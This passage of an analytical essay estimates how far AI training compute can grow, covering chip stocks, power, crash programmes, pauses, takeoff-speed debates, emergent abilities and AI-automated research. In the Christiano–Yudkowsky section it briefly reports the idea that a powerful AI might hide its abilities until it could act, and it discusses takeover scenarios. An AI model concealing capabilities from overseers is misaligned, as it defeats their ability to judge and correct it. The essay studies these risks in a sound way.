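Multiplying this by the size of a stock of chips gives the largest 100-day run the stock could support. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5.

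### The ceiling

OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated this mainly from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power that OpenAI disclosed, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.2 million. Used together for 100 days, these chips could have completed about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, six times as much as the largest known run, GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, though the estimate is uncertain enough that it may have had more than OpenAI. Anthropic had about 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million.

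Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that data centres take about three months to install new chips, which leaves 16 million in operation. A 100-day run on all of them would have used 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP, or sixty times Astra's compute.

Both stocks have grown a lot since. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total, so all the companies it covers shipped about 4.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly shipments have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, companies would have shipped nearly 22 million more in the first three quarters of 2026, for a total of 42 million. If installation takes three months, all of them would be running by the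 end of the year.

Two other figures support this estimate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and 2.6 times 16 million is also 42 million. It also estimates that shipments of Google's TPU chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If shipments had grown 2.5-fold a year from 976,000 in late 2025, they would have reached 1.94 million by that quarter.

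Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI will reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and expects OpenAI's computing power to grow roughly fourfold over the year, to about 7 million H100-equivalents.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 6 × 10^27 | 6 |
| World, end of 2025 | 16 million | 5.5 × 10^28 | 60 |
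| Largest single site, 2026 | 1.1 million | 3.8 × 10^27 | 4 |
| OpenAI, end of 2026 (forecast) | 7 million | 2.4 × 10^28 | 26 |
| World, end of 2026 (estimate) | 42 million | 1.5 × 10^29 | 150 |

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Chips run about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, which would double the compute of every run in the table. Major labs now widely use 8-bit numbers for training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Training for nine months instead of 100 days would multiply the compute by another 2.7. Even with both changes, the world's entire stock of chips would reach only about 830 times Astra's compute, so nobody could make a thousandfold jump at the end of 2026.

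### Why nobody could use all of it

The world's AI chips are spread across many owners and sites. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they rent much of it out. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has less than 3% of the estimated world total.

Colossus 2 could support a training run with four times Astra's compute in 100 days, or about eleven times in nine months. A tenfold step is therefore close to the limit for any single site in 2026. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in November. That equals 400,000 Blackwell chips, the number planned for Astra's successor, so the next run could use the whole site.

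Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and projects that Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million at the New Mexico site by the end of 2028. A nine-month training run there could be about fifty times the size of Astra.

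To go further, a developer has to connect several sites. The chips at each site work on different parts of the training data, and the sites must keep exchanging updates so that they all train the same model. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, across several clusters. In a 2024 study of the physical limits on training, Epoch AI estimated that connections of 4 to 20 petabits per second would support runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. It thought developers could build such connections by 2030 but would find it harder to get enough electricity. But training across separate campuses was uncommon in mid-2026, and the only examples Epoch AI knew of were smaller than the largest runs.

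Most of the chips are also already in use. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. If it used all of its compute for one training run, it would have to shut off ChatGPT for 100 days and stop its other research. With half of its forecast hardware, it could train a model about 13 times the size of Astra in 16-bit arithmetic, but it would still have to stop nearly all experiments.

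Demand makes it expensive to move chips from serving customers to training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the hardware to supply them. But a company could still move chips to training for a short time. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that a company might give as much as 80% of its capacity to training at the start of a large run. For OpenAI at the end of 2026, that share would allow a run about twenty times the size of Astra.

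OpenAI trained Astra on about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 14% of what it had at the end of 2025. So a leading developer could make a somewhat larger jump than usual without buying more chips, if it were willing to give up enough revenue and research.

### Power, chips and time

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each physical limit would allow by 2030. It assumed that one company could get 10% to 40% of the available supply and that a run could last two to nine months.

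| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 11 to 320 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 21 to 2,100 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 110 to 5,300 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 64 to 210,000 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 3,200 to 110,000 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 210 times Astra's compute, would probably be possible by 2030, with power likely to be the first constraint. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 27 megawatts to train. But Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed per unit of compute by a factor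 of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

Developers have since planned for more power than the study expected. Its central estimate was that about 30 gigawatts would be available for all AI data centres in the United States in 2030. OpenAI alone forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. In June 2026, *OpenAI рассматривает аренду кампуса ЦОД в Огайо мощностью 10 ГВт* (ServerNews, 2026) reported that OpenAI was negotiating to lease a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, which would cost at least $500 billion to build and open its first phase in 2028. By August the plan was for 8 gigawatts. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reported that Nvidia agreed to back an initial 4.25 gigawatts.

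At 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, 4.25 gigawatts would power about 5.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for a 100-day run with around twenty times Astra's compute. If chips keep becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, then two years later the same power would support a run with nearly forty times Astra's compute.

A developer has to commit to this power years before it trains the model. The most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build. Epoch AI thought that a company willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could expand its supply within three to five years of deciding to. Data centres can go up faster. xAI built the first Colossus in just over four months, though people in the industry usually consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025).

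More spending also raises chip production only slowly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers. In late 2025 the slowest were probably the memory makers. A Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the most significant in his 25 years in the industry.

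A training run with a thousand times Astra's compute would need about 100 million H100-equivalents for nine months in 16-bit arithmetic. If shipments keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chip companies will have sold that many in total by the second half of 2027. A single developer would then need every AI chip in the world for the run, or half of them with 8-bit arithmetic.

### Why not train for longer?

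A developer short of chips could in principle train a model for several years. But chips and methods keep improving, and a run that starts early doesn't benefit from later improvements.

Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a certain date and can't change its chips or methods once training starts. A run of T years has to start T years before that date. Its effective compute is proportional to

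T × e^(−gT),

where g is the yearly rate at which chips and methods improve. The best length is T = 1/g. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at threefold a year and the improvement in computation per dollar at 1.35-fold. That makes g equal to ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length about 8.6 months. A three-year run finishing on the same date would have only about a sixth as much effective compute.

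The best length for a training run depends on how fast methods improve, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the best length is 6 to 14 months. Engineers can add new chips partway through a run, which makes long runs less wasteful than the formula implies.

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of the largest language models has increased 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer training has provided about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. On that trend, runs would reach the nine-month limit around 2027. Astra probably trained for a little under five months, so a successor that trained for nine would gain less than a factor of two in compute from the extra time. Once runs reach the limit, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

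The latency limit applies even to a developer with unlimited chips. During training, each piece of text has to pass through the model's layers in order, and each update has to finish before the next begins. More chips allow more text to be processed in each update, but past a certain point the extra text improves the update less and less. A larger model therefore still needs more updates, and each takes some minimum time. Above some size, a training run can't be finished within nine months with any number of chips. Epoch AI estimated that this size is between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP on 2024 hardware. A thousandfold jump from Astra would end below that range, so a developer would run short of power and chips long before reaching the latency limit.

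### Growing by taking a larger share

OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing power faster than the world's total has grown. OpenAI's grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. They could do this because others had most of the AI chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the two companies had 15% to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together had less than half. The rest were used for things such as smaller developers' models, social media recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

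The two companies can't keep growing faster than the world's total compute for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% of that total, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. At the more recent world growth rate of 2.6-fold, they would reach 80% in a little over three years. If Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were also expanding quickly, the two companies' share would have to stop rising sooner.

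AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* made a similar division in 2025. It projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, as the world's stock grew 2.25-fold and the company's share of it grew 1.5-fold. The world's stock has so far grown faster than projected, which gives developers more chips even if their share stays the same.

Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total. At fourfold annual growth, a developer that always uses the same fraction of its compute for its largest run can take a tenfold step every 20 months. At 2.5-fold annual growth, it has to wait 30 months. If it still wants a new flagship every 20 months, its steps shrink to about 4.6-fold.

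Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth at that point would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even after allowing for cheaper computation. Spending would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Developers could then keep taking large steps, but only because earlier models had already changed the economy, so they would still be scaling up step by step.

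In 2024, Astral Codex Ten published a rougher calculation with a similar result. It assumed that each GPT generation would need 30 times as much compute as the last. A model three generations after GPT-4 would then need 15 times as many computers as existed in the world. If the generations came five years apart, the model would need only about a third of the world's computers, because the world would have built many more by then.

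A developer can still make one unusually large jump by putting more of its existing compute into a single training run. Final training runs have used only about 5% of OpenAI's compute, so raising that share to 50% would allow a run ten times larger with no new chips. But OpenAI could do this only once, and scaling up the next model would again depend on growth in its total compute.

### A government crash programme

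A government could amass more chips than any single company has by taking over those of several companies. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. *IV. The Project*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicted that by around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether they needed such a project.

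Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 how large a training run an American government project could produce. They assumed that the project would combine private companies' computing resources and spend about as much of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Those peaks were 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP, which would be $122 billion and $244 billion a year at 2025 GDP. Berg and Ho also assumed plenty of political support, because they wanted to find the physical limits.

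Their first estimate was based on spending. Three years of spending at Apollo's level, with 80% going to hardware whose computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, would support a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. For the second, they projected Nvidia's sales to American customers and combined those chips into one project, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Their overall estimate was a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which was 500 times larger than any known model at the time and is about 210 times the size of Astra.

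Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If that share holds, the country will have about 30 million H100-equivalents in operation by the end of 2026, a year earlier than Berg and Ho projected. All of them together could complete 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days using 8-bit arithmetic.

Their power estimate looks too low, however. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, and pointed out that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use emergency powers to direct some of that to the project. But they seem to have assumed that a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic also draws 40% of its maximum power. Without that assumption, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts. Scaling up from OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents,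 partly on older chips, gives an even higher figure. A project spread over existing data centres would already have most of the power, but it would have to train one model across all of them.

Extra money would matter less than it did in the 1940s or 1960s. Worldwide AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP, so another 0.8% of GDP would increase it by only about a quarter. Combining the companies' hardware would matter more. Berg and Ho estimated that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. The figures for late 2026 are consistent with that estimate, since 30 million H100-equivalents is a little over four times OpenAI's forecast stock.

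Berg and Ho themselves cautioned that a war over Taiwan, which might lead a government to start such a project, could also cut off its supply of chips. Buying so much hardware at once would raise its price, and engineers would still need time for test runs, which they can't speed up much by adding chips. A project that started from Astra and did one run with ten times Astra's compute before attempting the full 210 times would have scaled up in two steps.

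No such consolidation had appeared in Epoch AI's data by mid-2026. The large sites it tracked included Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate projects, and all the named owners of the tracked sites were companies.

China has much less hardware to combine. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to The New York Times, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 by then, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. On these estimates, a 100-day run using all of China's chips would have reached only four to seven times Astra's compute, compared with about six times for OpenAI alone.

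A Chinese project could not easily do this at one site either. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity and could complete less than a third of Astra's training in 100 days. Export controls have kept Huawei from using TSMC, and in the last quarter of 2025 it shipped less than a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia. A crash programme could enlarge China's next model considerably, but it would have to make up most of the difference in hardware before it could jump far ahead of American companies.

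### Hardware that piles up during a pause

The other route to a large jump is a compute overhang. Suppose governments forbid training runs larger than Astra's for three years, but companies keep buying chips. When the limit ends, a developer could use all the new hardware at once and skip the intermediate models it would otherwise have trained.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended building large models early. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he argued that if developers always train the largest model their chips allow, AI can advance only as fast as the chip supply, which normally grows slowly. Reports in 2024 that Altman wanted $7 trillion to expand chip production weakened this argument, because a sudden increase in supply could also cause a large jump.

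The strength of the argument depends on what companies would do with their chip budgets during a pause. At the growth rates above, chip companies will have sold about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, 33 million of them in 2026. The table shows three scenarios for the following three years. In the last two, computation per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year. The final column shows how large a step a developer could take after those three years if it could have taken a tenfold step at the start and kept the same share of the world's chips.

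| Chip purchases during the pause | World total after three years | Increase | Possible step afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year | 860 million | 16× | 160× |
| Spending stays at its 2026 level | 240 million | 4.5× | 45× |
| Spending falls to a quarter of its 2026 level | 100 million | 1.9× | 19× |

The first row is the least plausible case, though it is the one people usually have in mind. Companies buy chips partly to train larger models and partly because they expect those models to earn more. A pause removes the first reason and weakens the second. Astral Codex Ten compares AI investment to an epidemic, in which each generation of models has to be exciting enough to attract the money for the next. If it isn't, the boom fades, and chip factories add capacity only gradually. A limit on training would prevent the next generation.

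Spending might not fall straight away, though. Developers would still need chips to serve their customers, and current demand exceeds supply. More than half of the world's AI compute belongs to users other than the five leading developers, and many of those users don't depend on ever larger models. Developers have also signed contracts they can't cancel. Anthropic's alone come to $441 billion, so it would keep receiving hardware for some time even if its training plans changed.

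Those chips would be in use during the pause. The world's stock at the end of 2026 could already support a run 150 times larger than Astra, but its owners are using it for other things. After a pause, a developer would again have to take chips from paying customers or persuade other companies to give theirs up. Epoch AI found that developers published the last leading model trained on a given chip about 3.9 years after the chip's release, so some of the hardware bought before a three-year pause would also be nearing the end of its use for the largest runs.

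Better algorithms could add to the jump even if chip purchases collapsed. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, three years of progress would multiply effective compute by 27. The 19-fold increase in raw compute in the table's last row would then become a more than 500-fold increase in effective compute. Progress would probably be slower than that during a pause, because researchers could not test their ideas in larger runs and lower spending would leave them with fewer chips for experiments.

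## Whether gradual growth in compute brings gradual growth in capability

Limits on money and hardware keep developers from enlarging their models a thousandfold at once. But an ordinary tenfold increase could take AI from moderately useful to transformative if capability doesn't grow as smoothly as compute. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent researchers on the risks of AI, have long disagreed about how likely this is.

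### Christiano's argument

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version, because it is easier to build, and that this version will also be valuable enough to change the world. If a company could raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, he reasoned, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed the economy, and would then have had six months of enormous profits.

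Christiano made the testable prediction that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

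### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would come first, but not that they would have much effect. He compared AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.999 new neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, and if it releases 1.001, the reaction grows. The two reactions differ by only 0.2% at each generation, but after 10,000 generations the first has shrunk about 22,000-fold and the second has grown by about the same factor. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to cross a similar threshold.

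He also pointed to human evolution. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first made little difference to the world, while the second led to mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships. If AI is similar, developers might take several large steps with modest results and then one of the same size with transformative results.

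Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. Simple changes might have made them much better at it, but there was little selection pressure for those changes. AI companies are trying to make their models useful, so he expected them to find such improvements while the models are still weak. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not selected humans for their ability to build nuclear plants either. Human brains evolved for simpler tasks and turned out to work for many others, so he thought AI developers might also come across a design that is much more general than they expected.

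Christiano's answer depends on developers noticing easy improvements quickly, which they don't always do. For example, the large gains from more reinforcement learning had been available for some time before developers found them in 2024, though they were much smaller than the gap in capability between chimpanzees and humans.

The two also disagreed about the economy. Yudkowsky expected regulation to delay the benefits of weaker AI, so that a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car years before it could sell one. He didn't expect regulation to delay an AI powerful enough to end the world. Such an AI might also hide its abilities until it could act on them, which would make progress look slow until then. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would hold AI back, and expected AI to speed up work in factories, chipmaking and many other industries.

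Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre version might come only a month or an hour earlier.

Christiano thought sudden advances such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, happened when a large laboratory entered a field that had received little money. He thought it would be much harder for a developer to pull ahead in an industry that already spent hundreds of billions of dollars. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

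### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Spending has grown quickly, but not in one large jump. Capital spending by the five largest American builders of AI infrastructure roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026. Weaker AI has also earned a lot of money, as Christiano expected, and developers have used the revenue to train better models.

But he underestimated how much. In 2021 he guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would quickly reach revenue of less than $10 million a year and then double annually, which implies at most about $320 million by 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion in October. If even a tenth of that came from coding, it would be 25 times his figure. The success of coding assistants is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because Yudkowsky had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would surprise him much.

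Revenue has also grown in bursts, first after ChatGPT and again, as You and Bye suggest, when coding agents became good enough. This fits Yudkowsky's point that a small improvement can matter a lot if it crosses a threshold, though crossing these thresholds led to a boom in sales rather than an AI takeover.

Christiano's economic test is still unresolved, but there may be little time left to meet it. World output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, the rate that would double it in four years. If the first one-year doubling began at the end of 2030, the four-year doubling would have to begin by the end of 2026 for the prediction to hold. If transformative AI arrived early, the prediction would therefore probably fail even if every model were only slightly better than the last, because the test depends on how quickly the economy adopts AI as well as how smoothly AI improves.

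### How many models fit in the gap

Davidson (2023), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, framed the dispute as a question about compute in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He compared AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, with AI that could do all of them as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority.

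He estimated that the more capable AI would need about 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute to train. Because his evidence conflicted, he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

| Evidence | Implied gap (orders of magnitude) |
| --- | --- |
| Two more improvements as large as GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 5 |
| Brain size and ability in humans and other animals | About 2 |
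| Some tasks may need training on problems that take weeks or months | More than 5 |
| Companies may find it hard to automate only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |

The estimate from brains starts with a correlation in humans, in which a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolated this "heroically" to a brain ten times larger, which would give about 120 extra points, and he thought that would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need a hundred times as much training compute.

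This treats intelligence as a single scale. In a summary post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson notes that AI has large advantages over people at some tasks and not others. It could therefore automate 20% of tasks long before the rest, which would widen the gap.

The width of the gap determines how many models a developer would train while crossing it. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year and algorithms have improved threefold a year, so effective compute has grown 15-fold a year. At these rates, a tenfold step in training compute takes about 17 months. Better algorithms add a factor of nearly five over that time, so each step multiplies effective compute by about 48. The table assumes that a developer has just trained a model that can do 20% of tasks.

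| Gap in effective compute | Tenfold steps in training compute | Models in between | Time at recent rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10× | 0.6 | None | 10 months |
| 10,000× | 2.4 | 2 | 3.4 years |
| 100,000,000× | 4.8 | 4 | 6.8 years |

If the compute gap is only tenfold, a developer that scales up tenfold at a time could go from a model that does a fifth of all cognitive work to one that does all of it in one ordinary step. Scaling up incrementally therefore doesn't guarantee models of intermediate ability.

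Davidson expected progress to accelerate during the crossing, because AI would take over part of AI research. In his model, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. The lower figure includes only the gain from people moving to the remaining tasks, while the higher one also includes the gain from almost unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. Automating 20% of research would therefore speed it up by a factor of 1.25 to 1.95, and automating half would do so by a factor of 2 to 8.

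A simple version of the model without this feedback took eight years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude, while the full model took about five years. When Davidson ran the full model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years. A smooth curve can therefore be steep enough to produce rapid change without a threshold like Yudkowsky's.

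The model can't show whether there is such a threshold, because Davidson assumed a continuous relationship between effective compute and the share of tasks AI can do. His code also links the difficulty of the easiest tasks to that of the hardest, though there is no obvious reason to expect this link in the real world. If a user makes full automation harder but leaves the 20% point unchanged, the model makes the first few per cent of tasks easier.

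Davidson's best guess is that training an AI to do 20% of tasks would take 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. GPT-6 Astra's training used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but with much better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, that is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If it has doubled every two and a half years, which is Davidson's more cautious assumption, the equivalent is about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Under these two assumptions, Astra's training compute would be between two and four orders of magnitude short of what 20% of tasks requires.

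Revenue also suggests that AI is well short of it. Davidson valued 1% of cognitive tasks at around $500 billion a year, about four times the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But revenue depends on what customers have already adopted, so AI may be able to do much more than its revenue suggests.

### Smooth error and sudden abilities

A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows, but its score on a particular task may not rise smoothly. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe a well-known example in which accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% to 8% and then to 80% as models grew.

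Much of that jump can come from the scoring, because an answer with one wrong digit gets no credit. The right-hand column below shows how often a model would need to get each digit right to reach these scores, if every answer had four digits and errors were independent.

| Parameters | Whole answer right | Each digit right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

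Accuracy on single digits rises much more evenly. The second model is also only about twice as large as the first, while the third is 13 times as large as the second, so a model sized between the second and third might have scored somewhere in the middle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a pass mark can make a smooth rise in the underlying score look like a leap. It recommends looking for a continuous measure before calling an ability sudden.

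Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many reported leaps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sharp rises in GPT-3's scores largely disappeared. Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can reward answers that are far from correct. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also cite tasks, including French-to-English translation, on which scores jumped even with partial credit.

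Other experiments found thresholds that did not depend on pass marks. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which covered exams and maths problems, models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then rose gradually rather than jumping. On the exam questions, the probability that models gave to the correct answer showed the same threshold. A developer that had tested only models above that loss would have seen no sign of the coming improvement.

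Random variation between training runs can also make a gain in capability look more sudden. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. On an addition task, some runs learned a method that worked for longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose gradually with model size, but training only one model at each size could show a sudden jump.

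The researchers found a similar split in language models. They reset the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture that was 10% exam questions. Some copies learned to answer in the right format and others scored near zero. A model three times larger succeeded consistently. The split also appeared in a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method alone did not cause it. Developers can afford only one or a few runs at full scale. If this also happens in large models, a test run could fail by chance, and the next step up in scale could then look like a breakthrough.

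Most of this evidence comes from small models, and larger surveys show fewer jumps. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analyzed more than 5,000 models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But an average over many models can hide a jump in one developer's series.

Changing the measure doesn't change what people can use a model for. A bank can't use software that gets only 95% of the digits right. As Cotra suggested, a model may become useful for long jobs quite suddenly, once it makes few enough mistakes. The choice of measure explains many of the jumps on benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out jumps in economic value.

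### Better algorithms on the same hardware

A developer can also make a large step in capability without a larger training run. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls.

| Estimate | Compute efficiency doubles every | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson's assumption for training human-level AI | 30 months | 1.3× | 8.3 years |
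| OpenAI, image recognition | 16 months | 1.7× | 4.4 years |
| Epoch AI, image recognition | 10 months | 2.3× | 2.8 years |
| Epoch AI's threefold yearly estimate | 7.6 months | 3× | 2.1 years |

At the fastest of these rates, a developer that never enlarged its training runs would gain as much from two years of research as from a tenfold increase in training compute. At Davidson's rate, the same gain would take more than eight years. He chose a low figure because progress on a narrow test such as image recognition might not carry over fully to training human-level AI.

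Progress is also uneven, which the averages don't show. The reinforcement learning methods behind GPT-5 improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, and they arrived within months. If a developer scales up compute tenfold just after finding a method equivalent to another tenfold increase, its effective compute grows a hundredfold, although its spending looks gradual.

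### When AI does the research

Algorithmic progress could become much faster if AI did the research. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, those researchers can improve the software again. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research done so far doubles. Davidson estimated from past progress that r was about 1.25, though he called the data very uncertain. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/1.25), or 1.74, times as much research as the one before. But twice as many AIs are doing the research, so the doubling takes only 87% as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

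| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain if the first doubling takes a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 119% | 25 months |
| 1 | 100% | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 87% | 6 months |
| 2 | 71% | 3 months |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, much like Yudkowsky's chain reaction. However, even at an r of 0.8, software would improve a thousandfold in about two years, so an r slightly below 1 would not prevent a gain of that size.

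Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson now works, has studied this possibility in more detail. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden used a central estimate for r of about 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress at the recent rate of 15-fold a year would increase effective compute about 3,400-fold, most of the way across Davidson's central gap, and a developer could make that increase with no new chips.

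The calculation assumes that the number of researchers limits progress. But researchers also need chips for experiments, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed cluster would spend much of their time waiting. Shulman's point that some software progress really comes from having more hardware also implies that adding researchers without adding chips would help less. If experiments are the main limit, doubling the number of AI researchers would much less than double the speed of progress.

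According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

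A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

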